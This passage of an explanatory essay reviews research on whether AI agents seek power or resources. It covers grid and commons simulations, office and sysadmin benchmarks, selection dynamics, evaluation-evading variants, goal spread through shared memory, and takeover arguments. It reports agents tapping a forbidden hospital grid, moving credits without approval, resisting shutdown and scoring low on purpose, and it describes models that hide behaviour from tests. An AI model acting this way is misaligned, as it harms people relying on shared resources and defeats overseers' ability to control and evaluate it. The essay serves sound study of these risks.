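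An attack by a starving agent is poor evidence of accumulation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities, counts an action as power-seeking only if it aims at control, influence or a surplus beyond what short-term survival requires. By that standard, the attacks in the grid world were not power-seeking, because the agents attacked to survive.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether AI agents take power they don't need. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or, although the prompt prohibited it, take 10 units at a time from a grid that served hospitals and homes. In one condition, every agent started with enough power to survive without taking any more. Qwen-2.5-72B still tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per run, taking 197 units when the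 four agents together needed 52. When power was scarce, it tapped the grid 31.3 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid in either condition.

The run was too short for such a large surplus to be useful, which suggests a habit of taking power whenever it is available. Adding moral and emotional directions to the prompt lowered Qwen's average to 1.8 when resources were plentiful, but only to 20.8 when they were scarce. The behavior may also be imitation, because a choice between one's own survival and a hospital's electricity is a familiar kind of story.

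### Shared resources

Several experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes it, a pool holds up to 100 units, each agent chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles before the next round. Five agents who take 10 each can continue indefinitely, because the remaining 50 units grow back to 100. If they take 15 each, the pool recovers only to 50, and they empty it in the next round. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most models failed to sustain the pool, mainly because they reasoned poorly about long-term consequences. But GovSim's agents are instructed to maximize their long-run harvest, so it tests their foresight and can't show whether they would acquire resources without being told to.

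*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) removed that instruction. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 acted as households that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate. The researchers kept the households' demand the same across conditions and varied how fast the reserve refilled.

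When the reserve could refill as fast as the households used it, all three models kept it healthy, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When demand was 20% above the fastest possible refill rate, the reserve averaged 39 to 58% below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the households later lost service. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents could have sustained the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

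In the first half of these runs, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill, almost exactly what they needed. The rules capped each agent's request at its unmet demand, so the experiment could not have revealed hoarding. It does show how a whole group can end up with less when each agent follows a rule of covering its own present needs. Deliberate pursuit of the assigned goal is a poor explanation for the result, because the agents undermined their own future supply.

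Agents may also fail to put a check in place when they have the means. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a failing fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group but voted them down.

### Benchmarks of instrumental behaviour

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests models for instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that would help with almost any goal. Its 76 tasks cover themes such as hacking, self-copying and deception, and another model judges the answers. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25% of answers before reinforcement learning, 46% after 200 steps,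 and 12% at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase such reasoning in this model.

The peak is the least certain of these figures, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers behind it, little more than chance would produce. The researchers also labelled tasks by their wording, such as whether it was openly harmful, and these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. But they did not rewrite any task in calmer words, which would have been a better test for imitation. InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes, and an agent with real tools may act differently.

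*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, acted while administering a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks. A judge model looked for cases where they acquired resources or access, or resisted termination, beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40. Corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6% per model. Before correction, the rate of resource acquisition averaged 0.87%. To check the method, the researchers explicitly told one model to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them.

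Warning the agent that it would be terminated if it failed too many tests did not raise the rate, which was 1% with the warning alone and 2% without it. This is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, although Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier failures more often under the threat and said the threat was the reason. Some of the flagged cases probably resulted from confusion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started the next task on the list before anyone had assigned it.

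*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) has the most informative controls. It tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep cloud services running on a tight budget and could move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a job to scarce processors through an account with more privileges than its own. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

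The researchers then changed one feature at a time, with 210 runs for each version:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The agents seem to have taken resources to finish the assigned task. They almost always left the useless shortcut alone, so a habit of taking whatever is available explains the results poorly. Imitation of dramatic stories is also a poor explanation, because calling the task critical made no difference and adding existential language hardly changed how often the agents took resources. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it moved exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5, also 500 credits short, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

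A learned habit could still produce this pattern if the cue for it were the official route failing. The agent had tried that route first in 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records supported. To distinguish such a habit from reasoning about the task, an experimenter would have to present the cue without the benefit, as Greene and colleagues did when they dropped scented glass beads into ant nests.

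### Wording, setting and stated reasons

The UK AI Security Institute made changes of this kind on a larger scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which varied 12 features of 11 scenes and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six features, such as whether a forbidden act would work, should matter to an agent that pursues a goal. The other six, such as the date or irrelevant filler text, mostly should not, although this group also included instructions about how to behave. The two groups explained misbehaviour about equally well. The misbehaviour mostly consisted of acts like suppressing a message, so the result may not apply to acquiring resources.

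Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about how researchers build such scenes. If researchers keep adjusting a scene containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because they selected a version in which misbehaviour happened to be common.

In shutdown tests, some models interfered with attempts to switch them off. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions were ambiguous and that the models stopped resisting once the wording clearly put shutdown first. Clearer wording also reduced another apparent case of self-preservation. DeepSeek R1 scored low on easy arithmetic in about 60% of runs after reading that a high score would keep it from being deployed. When the researchers made clear that nobody wanted a low score,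 the rate fell to 4–7%.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but its explanations can depend on how someone asks. In a comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a reader discusses a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking opened a file containing the answer to a guessing game. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked about it as the model's own action, but never when they showed it the same record without presenting the action as its own.

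### Intrinsic power-seeking

Alexander Turner, whose theorems appeared earlier, has proposed that a model might seek power out of habit. People train agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks require money, computing capacity or permissions, so training reinforces the actions that obtain them. Turner argues that the model may come to favour gaining power for its own sake, whether or not it serves the task or a plan. He calls this intrinsic power-seeking. Such an agent might repeatedly reserve slightly more computing capacity than it needs, "just in case". Any single decision would look like an innocent mistake.

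One critic sees no difference between an intrinsic drive to acquire resources and ordinary instrumental behaviour. Keeping a reserve is prudent, like buying insurance, and a useful agent has to do some things without calculating their benefit every time. But when a reserve is clearly useless, a prudent agent should stop adding to it, while an agent with an intrinsic drive should continue.

By that test the evidence is mixed. Qwen-2.5-72B took far more power than it could use, as Turner predicts. The models in *Instrumental Choices* took the useless shortcut only once in 210 runs, which is evidence that they don't have a strong drive of this kind. Turner also predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, but none of these experiments compared the two.

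### Gains that vanish at the end of a run

Researchers can detect a local rule in these simulations more easily than they can detect accumulation, because most runs last a few dozen steps before they reset the world. An agent that hoards in one run starts the next with nothing. In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent spends its own budget whenever it generates text and stops operating when the budget runs out. The budget determines how much an agent can still do, so it is closer to power than points in a game are, but it too lasts only as long as the simulation.

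The grid world came closest to compounding growth. When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The prompt had listed reproduction among the available actions, so even agents that sometimes picked it at random could have started such growth. The offspring ran on the same model, so no variant could displace another. Running so many agents cost too much, so Masumori and Ikegami capped the population at 60 in later experiments.

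Short tests can also miss a tendency that would matter in long use. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that takes them 1.8% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. At the 0.87% rate in *SysAdmin*, an agent would acquire unneeded resources about once in every eleven runs of ten tasks, but 87 times in 10,000 tasks. Those resources would give the agent power only if it could keep and use them. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks, so that an agent's control over its surroundings has time to compound.

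## How training, deployment and copying select AI behaviour

Longer tests could show whether an AI agent's gains build up, but not whether its habit of acquiring resources would spread. The fastest cane toads reached new ground first and left offspring that inherited their speed, but an AI agent that reserves more computing capacity than it needs has no offspring to inherit the habit. By the logic of the Price equation, taking resources makes a habit more common only if it leads to more copies of that habit, and it is often unclear why it would in an AI system.

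### The missing-selection objection

Living things die unless they keep taking in energy, so natural selection gave them internal drives to find resources and avoid danger. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no such drives, because they produce answers for people and get their goals from users' prompts. He adds that they absorb human values from their training text. This weakens his conclusion, because that text also contains plenty of greed and ambition.

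Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* makes a more careful version of the objection. It responds to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argued that competition could weaken safety measures and leave natural selection to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: variants differ, some do better than others, and later versions resemble earlier ones. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could select systems for how well they kill.

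Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training differ in kind. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most animals, death then erases everything the brain has learned, and selection makes one small change to the genes. AI developers instead adjust the network they will use, and keep the result. A person who eats too much sugar today has a new brain that learned in a modern environment, not one that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope concludes that people's indifference to their reproductive success reveals little about how a trained network will behave in a new setting.

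Pope was mainly attacking forecasts of a sudden jump in AI abilities. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that fully explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every forecast. Pope's argument is still a good reason not to infer an AI system's motives from the history of a species, but it doesn't rule out acquisitive habits that come from reward. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better comparison. The mice that came to prefer fat within two days, for example, developed a habit that grew stronger because of its effects, without being copied.

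*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, if the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be likely to do what they were selected for. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what each process rewards.

### Where selection could act

| Process | What varies | What lasts | Does it reward acquiring power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The model's actions from one attempt to the next | Tendencies that led to high reward | Only where power helps with the task or raises the score |
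| Developers' choice | Candidate models and training methods | Models that pass tests and seem useful | Usually not, if developers notice it |
| Market adoption | Products and the tasks people give them | Products that customers pay for | Often, if the customer or company gets the gains |
| Shared memory and copied outputs | Notes, prompts and other text | Text that agents read and repeat | Yes, if the gains let more agents read and repeat it |

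Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit without copying anything. Suppose that a model reserves extra computing capacity with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. Its average reward is R₁ when it reserves the capacity and R₀ when it does not. A standard training method changes θ by an average of

Δθ = η p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The rest of the right-hand side is the covariance between reserving capacity and reward, which plays the same role as the covariance in the Price equation.

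If the model reserves capacity half the time, and succeeds in 80% of tasks with it and 70% without it, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so training makes the model reserve capacity more often. If the capacity makes no difference to success, the average change is zero. If developers deduct 0.2 points each time the model reserves capacity, the covariance becomes −0.025 and the model does it less often. If the model never reserves capacity, p is zero and training cannot reinforce the behaviour, however much it would improve results.

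A habit strengthened by training can continue after it stops being useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting them, although most were now useless. The surplus keys gave the agent no power, but the experiment shows that rewarding one thing can produce a habit of hoarding another.

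Developers then choose among the models that training produces, but they can reject a model for bad behaviour only if they notice it. Suppose that 1,000 candidate models include 800 harmless ones, 150 that openly take resources they don't need, and 50 that do so only when nobody is testing them. After testing, developers reject 90% of the models that take resources openly, 10% of those that do so only when untested, and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 820 models that remain, about 7% take resources they don't need, down from 20%. But three quarters of these do so only when untested, up from one quarter, which makes them harder to find.

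Programs can hide unwanted behaviour during tests without a plan to do so. Ngo and colleagues cite a population of digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. Selection favoured organisms that responded to the cues of a test, so the population evolved to stop the unwanted behaviour during researchers' evaluations and resume it afterwards.

Customers also select AI systems, mostly for usefulness. A system may be useful because it acquires resources, as when a firm keeps whichever trading agent earns the most. The firm gets the money, but may then give the agent more money to manage and wider permissions. A customer may also accept gains that nobody ordered, as British ministers did when they kept Sind. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce outcomes that no company intends, but deny that a ruthless market is the same as blind selection.

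When a developer copies a successful model, it copies all of the model's habits. A company might run a million copies of a model because it writes good code, and every copy would also have any tendency the model had to reserve spare capacity. That tendency would become common even though it played no part in the company's choice. The objection that selection for acquisitive habits is missing is therefore weaker against the claim that these habits could become widespread than against the claim that selection would keep strengthening them.

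### Copying without a breeder

Text that AI agents share comes closest to biological copying. Suppose a note in a shared memory contains an instruction to reserve spare capacity, and agents copy each note into an average of 1.1 new files before someone deletes it. After 50 rounds, there are about 117 times as many notes. If a monitor removes half of the new copies, the average falls to 0.55 and the notes die out. Spare capacity could also speed up the copying by letting more agents run, each of which might read the note. In that case, acquiring power would directly help the habit spread.

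The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn about systems that can evolve in this way. Their 2026 paper, summarized in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. According to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could also pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, without relying on random mutations. The three researchers want people to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

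Boudry agrees about the danger but argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it is further away than they suggest. Developers already improve models and prompts through cycles of variation and selection, but in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry counts these methods as domesticated because people set the benchmarks and control the copying. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. This principle gives a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the danger is close. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measuring when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

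Even AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent systems could choose which of their own features to keep, in which case their growth would follow a plan, though not a human one.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to predict which habits and motives these pressures would favour. It describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions, such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". A pattern has influence if removing it would noticeably change the system's behaviour. Patterns gain influence when they cause behaviour that leads training or developers to strengthen or keep them. The outcome also depends on which patterns were likely to form in the first place.

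Mallen and Shlegeris use a coding agent as their main example. On each task, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that judges the work. Their diagram runs from the agent's actions, through the tests and the score, to the reward, and then to the influence a pattern will have once the agent is in use. They evaluate a pattern by tracing how much the actions it causes would increase that influence.

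Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of them faulty, and an agent earns one point for each test it passes plus up to five from a reward model. An agent that writes the code its developers want passes nine tests and gets four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. Another agent also passes the faulty test and adds whatever raises its reward model score, for a total of 15. Training favours the second agent, although the developers would prefer the first. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could each earn the maximum score.

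| Motivation | Why it scores well in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It aims at reward, or at being selected | Keep doing whatever seems likely to be rewarded or selected |
| Scheming | It has a long-term goal and needs to be deployed to pursue it | Seek lasting power when an opportunity arises |
| A kludge | Many narrow motives together fit the training tasks | Behave much as it did in training, or in ways that depend on the motives |

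The kludge, a mixture of motives, is the closest match to an organism that executes its adaptations. One of its motives could be to gather resources during coding tasks, which Mallen and Shlegeris mention as a possible cause of reward. That motive would not earn the maximum reward by itself, but it could last as part of the mixture. Long-term power is different because it comes after selection in their diagram, so an agent that wants it needs some understanding of how being deployed would help it gain power.

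Kludges may not last as training becomes more varied. When an agent meets an unfamiliar task, its narrow habits may not apply, but it may still work out what would earn reward. Training then strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with language models, which learn general patterns because these help with more texts than memorized passages do. However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, so a few narrow motives could be enough. Narrow habits are also quicker to run and don't require the agent to understand its situation.

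Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect real systems to maximize reward. Current AI systems still behave much like the text they first learned from, and many probably never try some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. Mallen later clarified that their model also leaves out an AI system's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives.

Like the Price equation, the model can describe almost any outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that any behaviour can be redescribed as a set of narrow motives. Predicting behaviour therefore requires further evidence about what training rewards and which patterns are likely to form. The model's most useful result is that researchers cannot tell from an agent's training score which of the three motivations it has.

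### Motives that change after training

A model chosen for its behaviour at release may behave differently later if its motives change. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that wants reward on its current task from one that wants to keep its influence over what the AI does. Developers could expose the first kind by honestly offering it a high reward for bad behaviour. It would accept even if that meant never being deployed, whereas the second kind would refuse in order to stay in use. Removing every agent that accepts could therefore leave the ones that are harder to detect.

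An agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to help other agents seize power, and might report them if that paid better. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, describes how such agents could come to share a more ambitious goal:

1. One agent adopts a long-term goal. This might happen by chance, because someone gave it a very large task, or because it keeps having to cover up an earlier fault. It might also happen when the agent reflects on what "reward" means now that nobody is training it.
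2. The agent records the goal in memory files, messages or shared code, or affects later training.
3. Other agents read the goal, and some adopt it.
4. Those agents protect and spread it, because a long-term goal gives them a reason to recruit help. A desire for immediate reward gives them much less reason to preserve that desire.

The goal needs to arise only once, just as two officers with a plan were enough to draw Japan into Manchuria.

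This account is speculative, as its author says. The clearest example so far is the chatbot Grok, which for a time called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after the persona spread through shared text, but gained no resources from it. *Fitness-Seekers* also concedes in a footnote that long-term motives may not be the ones most concerned with shaping the future, since short-term motives can be affected too.

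Researchers could test the idea by having a red team play a hostile AI that controls a few randomly chosen actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere. Redwood Research also recommends limiting channels that people cannot read and auditing agents throughout their use.

### Christiano's argument about influence-seeking

Christiano's *What failure looks like* first describes how people could lose control even if no AI system seeks influence. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety. As automated systems get better at pursuing such measures, they may lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. People will correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections will become too complex for human reasoning and will themselves come from trial and error.

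Christiano then argues that some systems would start to seek influence for themselves:

1. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well.
2. If progress continues, some policies will understand the world well enough to pursue goals in it.
3. A policy that wants influence will perform well in training, because good performance is a way to get influence.
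4. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. Training might therefore find influence-seeking policies more often.

The last step relies on counting possible goals, so it faces Thorstad's objection that a count does not show how often a real process produces each one. Christiano points out, as reassurance, that training gradually modifies policies that already work, so it may produce a policy that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve the policy's score. He doubts that this protection would last, because once a policy is sophisticated enough, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the intended goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it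 would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only if the suppressor has some knowledge or understanding that the influence-seeker lacks. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. When AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to be automated too, and the same pressures then act on it.

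Tumour cells can escape immune cells, and the digital organisms evaded their evaluators, even though neither can think. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't depend on influence-seekers outthinking their overseers, as long as many variants face the same imperfect check and those that pass are kept or copied.

In Christiano's worst case, influence-seeking systems stay useful until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, because the systems would have less reason to cooperate with human institutions. Alternatively, leaders might one day find that their orders have no effect. Christiano admits that any precise version of this story is unlikely.

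### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking influence. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less need to consider what people want. Each firm or ministry might automate for sensible reasons of its own, and none would have to intend the overall result.

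Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. A company that no longer needs workers may still have money to influence politicians, who could then weaken the laws that protect people without work. Political scientists have long argued that states living on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. But these states still need people to run them, so they are only weak evidence about what full automation would do.

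Critics reply that people would still own the AI systems and could vote on how to use them. If the systems did what their owners asked, the owners could use them to look for any loss of control and help reverse it. On this view, the greater danger is that a few owners take power from everyone else. Kulveit (2025) answers in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people often dismiss a problem in one institution by relying on another. For example, they expect the state to correct the economy without asking whether the same pressures would weaken the state too.

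Kulveit's answer shows that these safeguards could fail together, but not that they would. The argument is strongest where keeping people in charge puts a firm or state at a competitive disadvantage. It is weaker where a government can set rules for all the competitors at once, as governments have done when they closed or merged their own agencies.

### Inspection and retraining

AI developers can study a model's internal computations, retrain it, and replace every copy they control. Nobody has comparable power over a wild species, such as the ability to change every cane toad in Australia overnight. But replacing the model would not recover money or access that earlier copies had already gained, and copies outside the developer's control would remain.

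Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "white-box selection" for choosing between models by examining their computations instead of their behaviour. This could be harder to evade than an ordinary test, because a model has little deliberate control over how its low-level computations look. But the tools are still imperfect, and if developers train a model against what a tool detects, they may only change the pattern enough that the tool misses it, which would again select for whatever passes the check.

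### A planner among the heuristics

Habits inside an AI system could also become organized in a way that a colony of ants cannot. *Value Formation* presents a toy model of how this might happen. An agent starts with many heuristics, each of which prompts an action in response to something in the agent's surroundings. When heuristics conflict, the agent follows the one with the strongest signal. Training then adds a general-purpose planner, which can search for actions that would bring about any specified result.

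In the model, the heuristics control the planner at first, because aiming it directly at reward would discard everything that training had built into them. For instance, one heuristic might set the planner to find more computing capacity. The planner gradually works out what each heuristic tends to achieve, partly by simulating how the heuristic would respond in different situations. It describes these results as goals and combines them, because acting on contradictory heuristics is slow and wasteful. Eventually it pursues the combined goals in situations that never arose while the heuristics were being learned, and takes over most decisions.

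The toy model does not test this argument about what training would favour, but there is some evidence for parts of it. Ngo and colleagues say an agent plans towards internal goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to reach the outcomes it favours. They cite experiments in which networks came to plan in simple games and navigation tasks, although nobody had explicitly designed them to. The extent to which larger systems planned was still an open question when they wrote.

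Heylighen doubts that a planner could reduce its values to one complete goal. Realistic situations contain too many interacting possibilities for any physical computer to evaluate, so an intelligent system has to rely on learned judgements about what is relevant. This is a good objection to the idea of a perfect maximizer, but a less ambitious planner could still combine a few acquisitive habits into a rough goal of having more resources, and then find ways to get them that training never rewarded. Its power would then be growing according to a plan, even if the habits behind the plan had formed separately.
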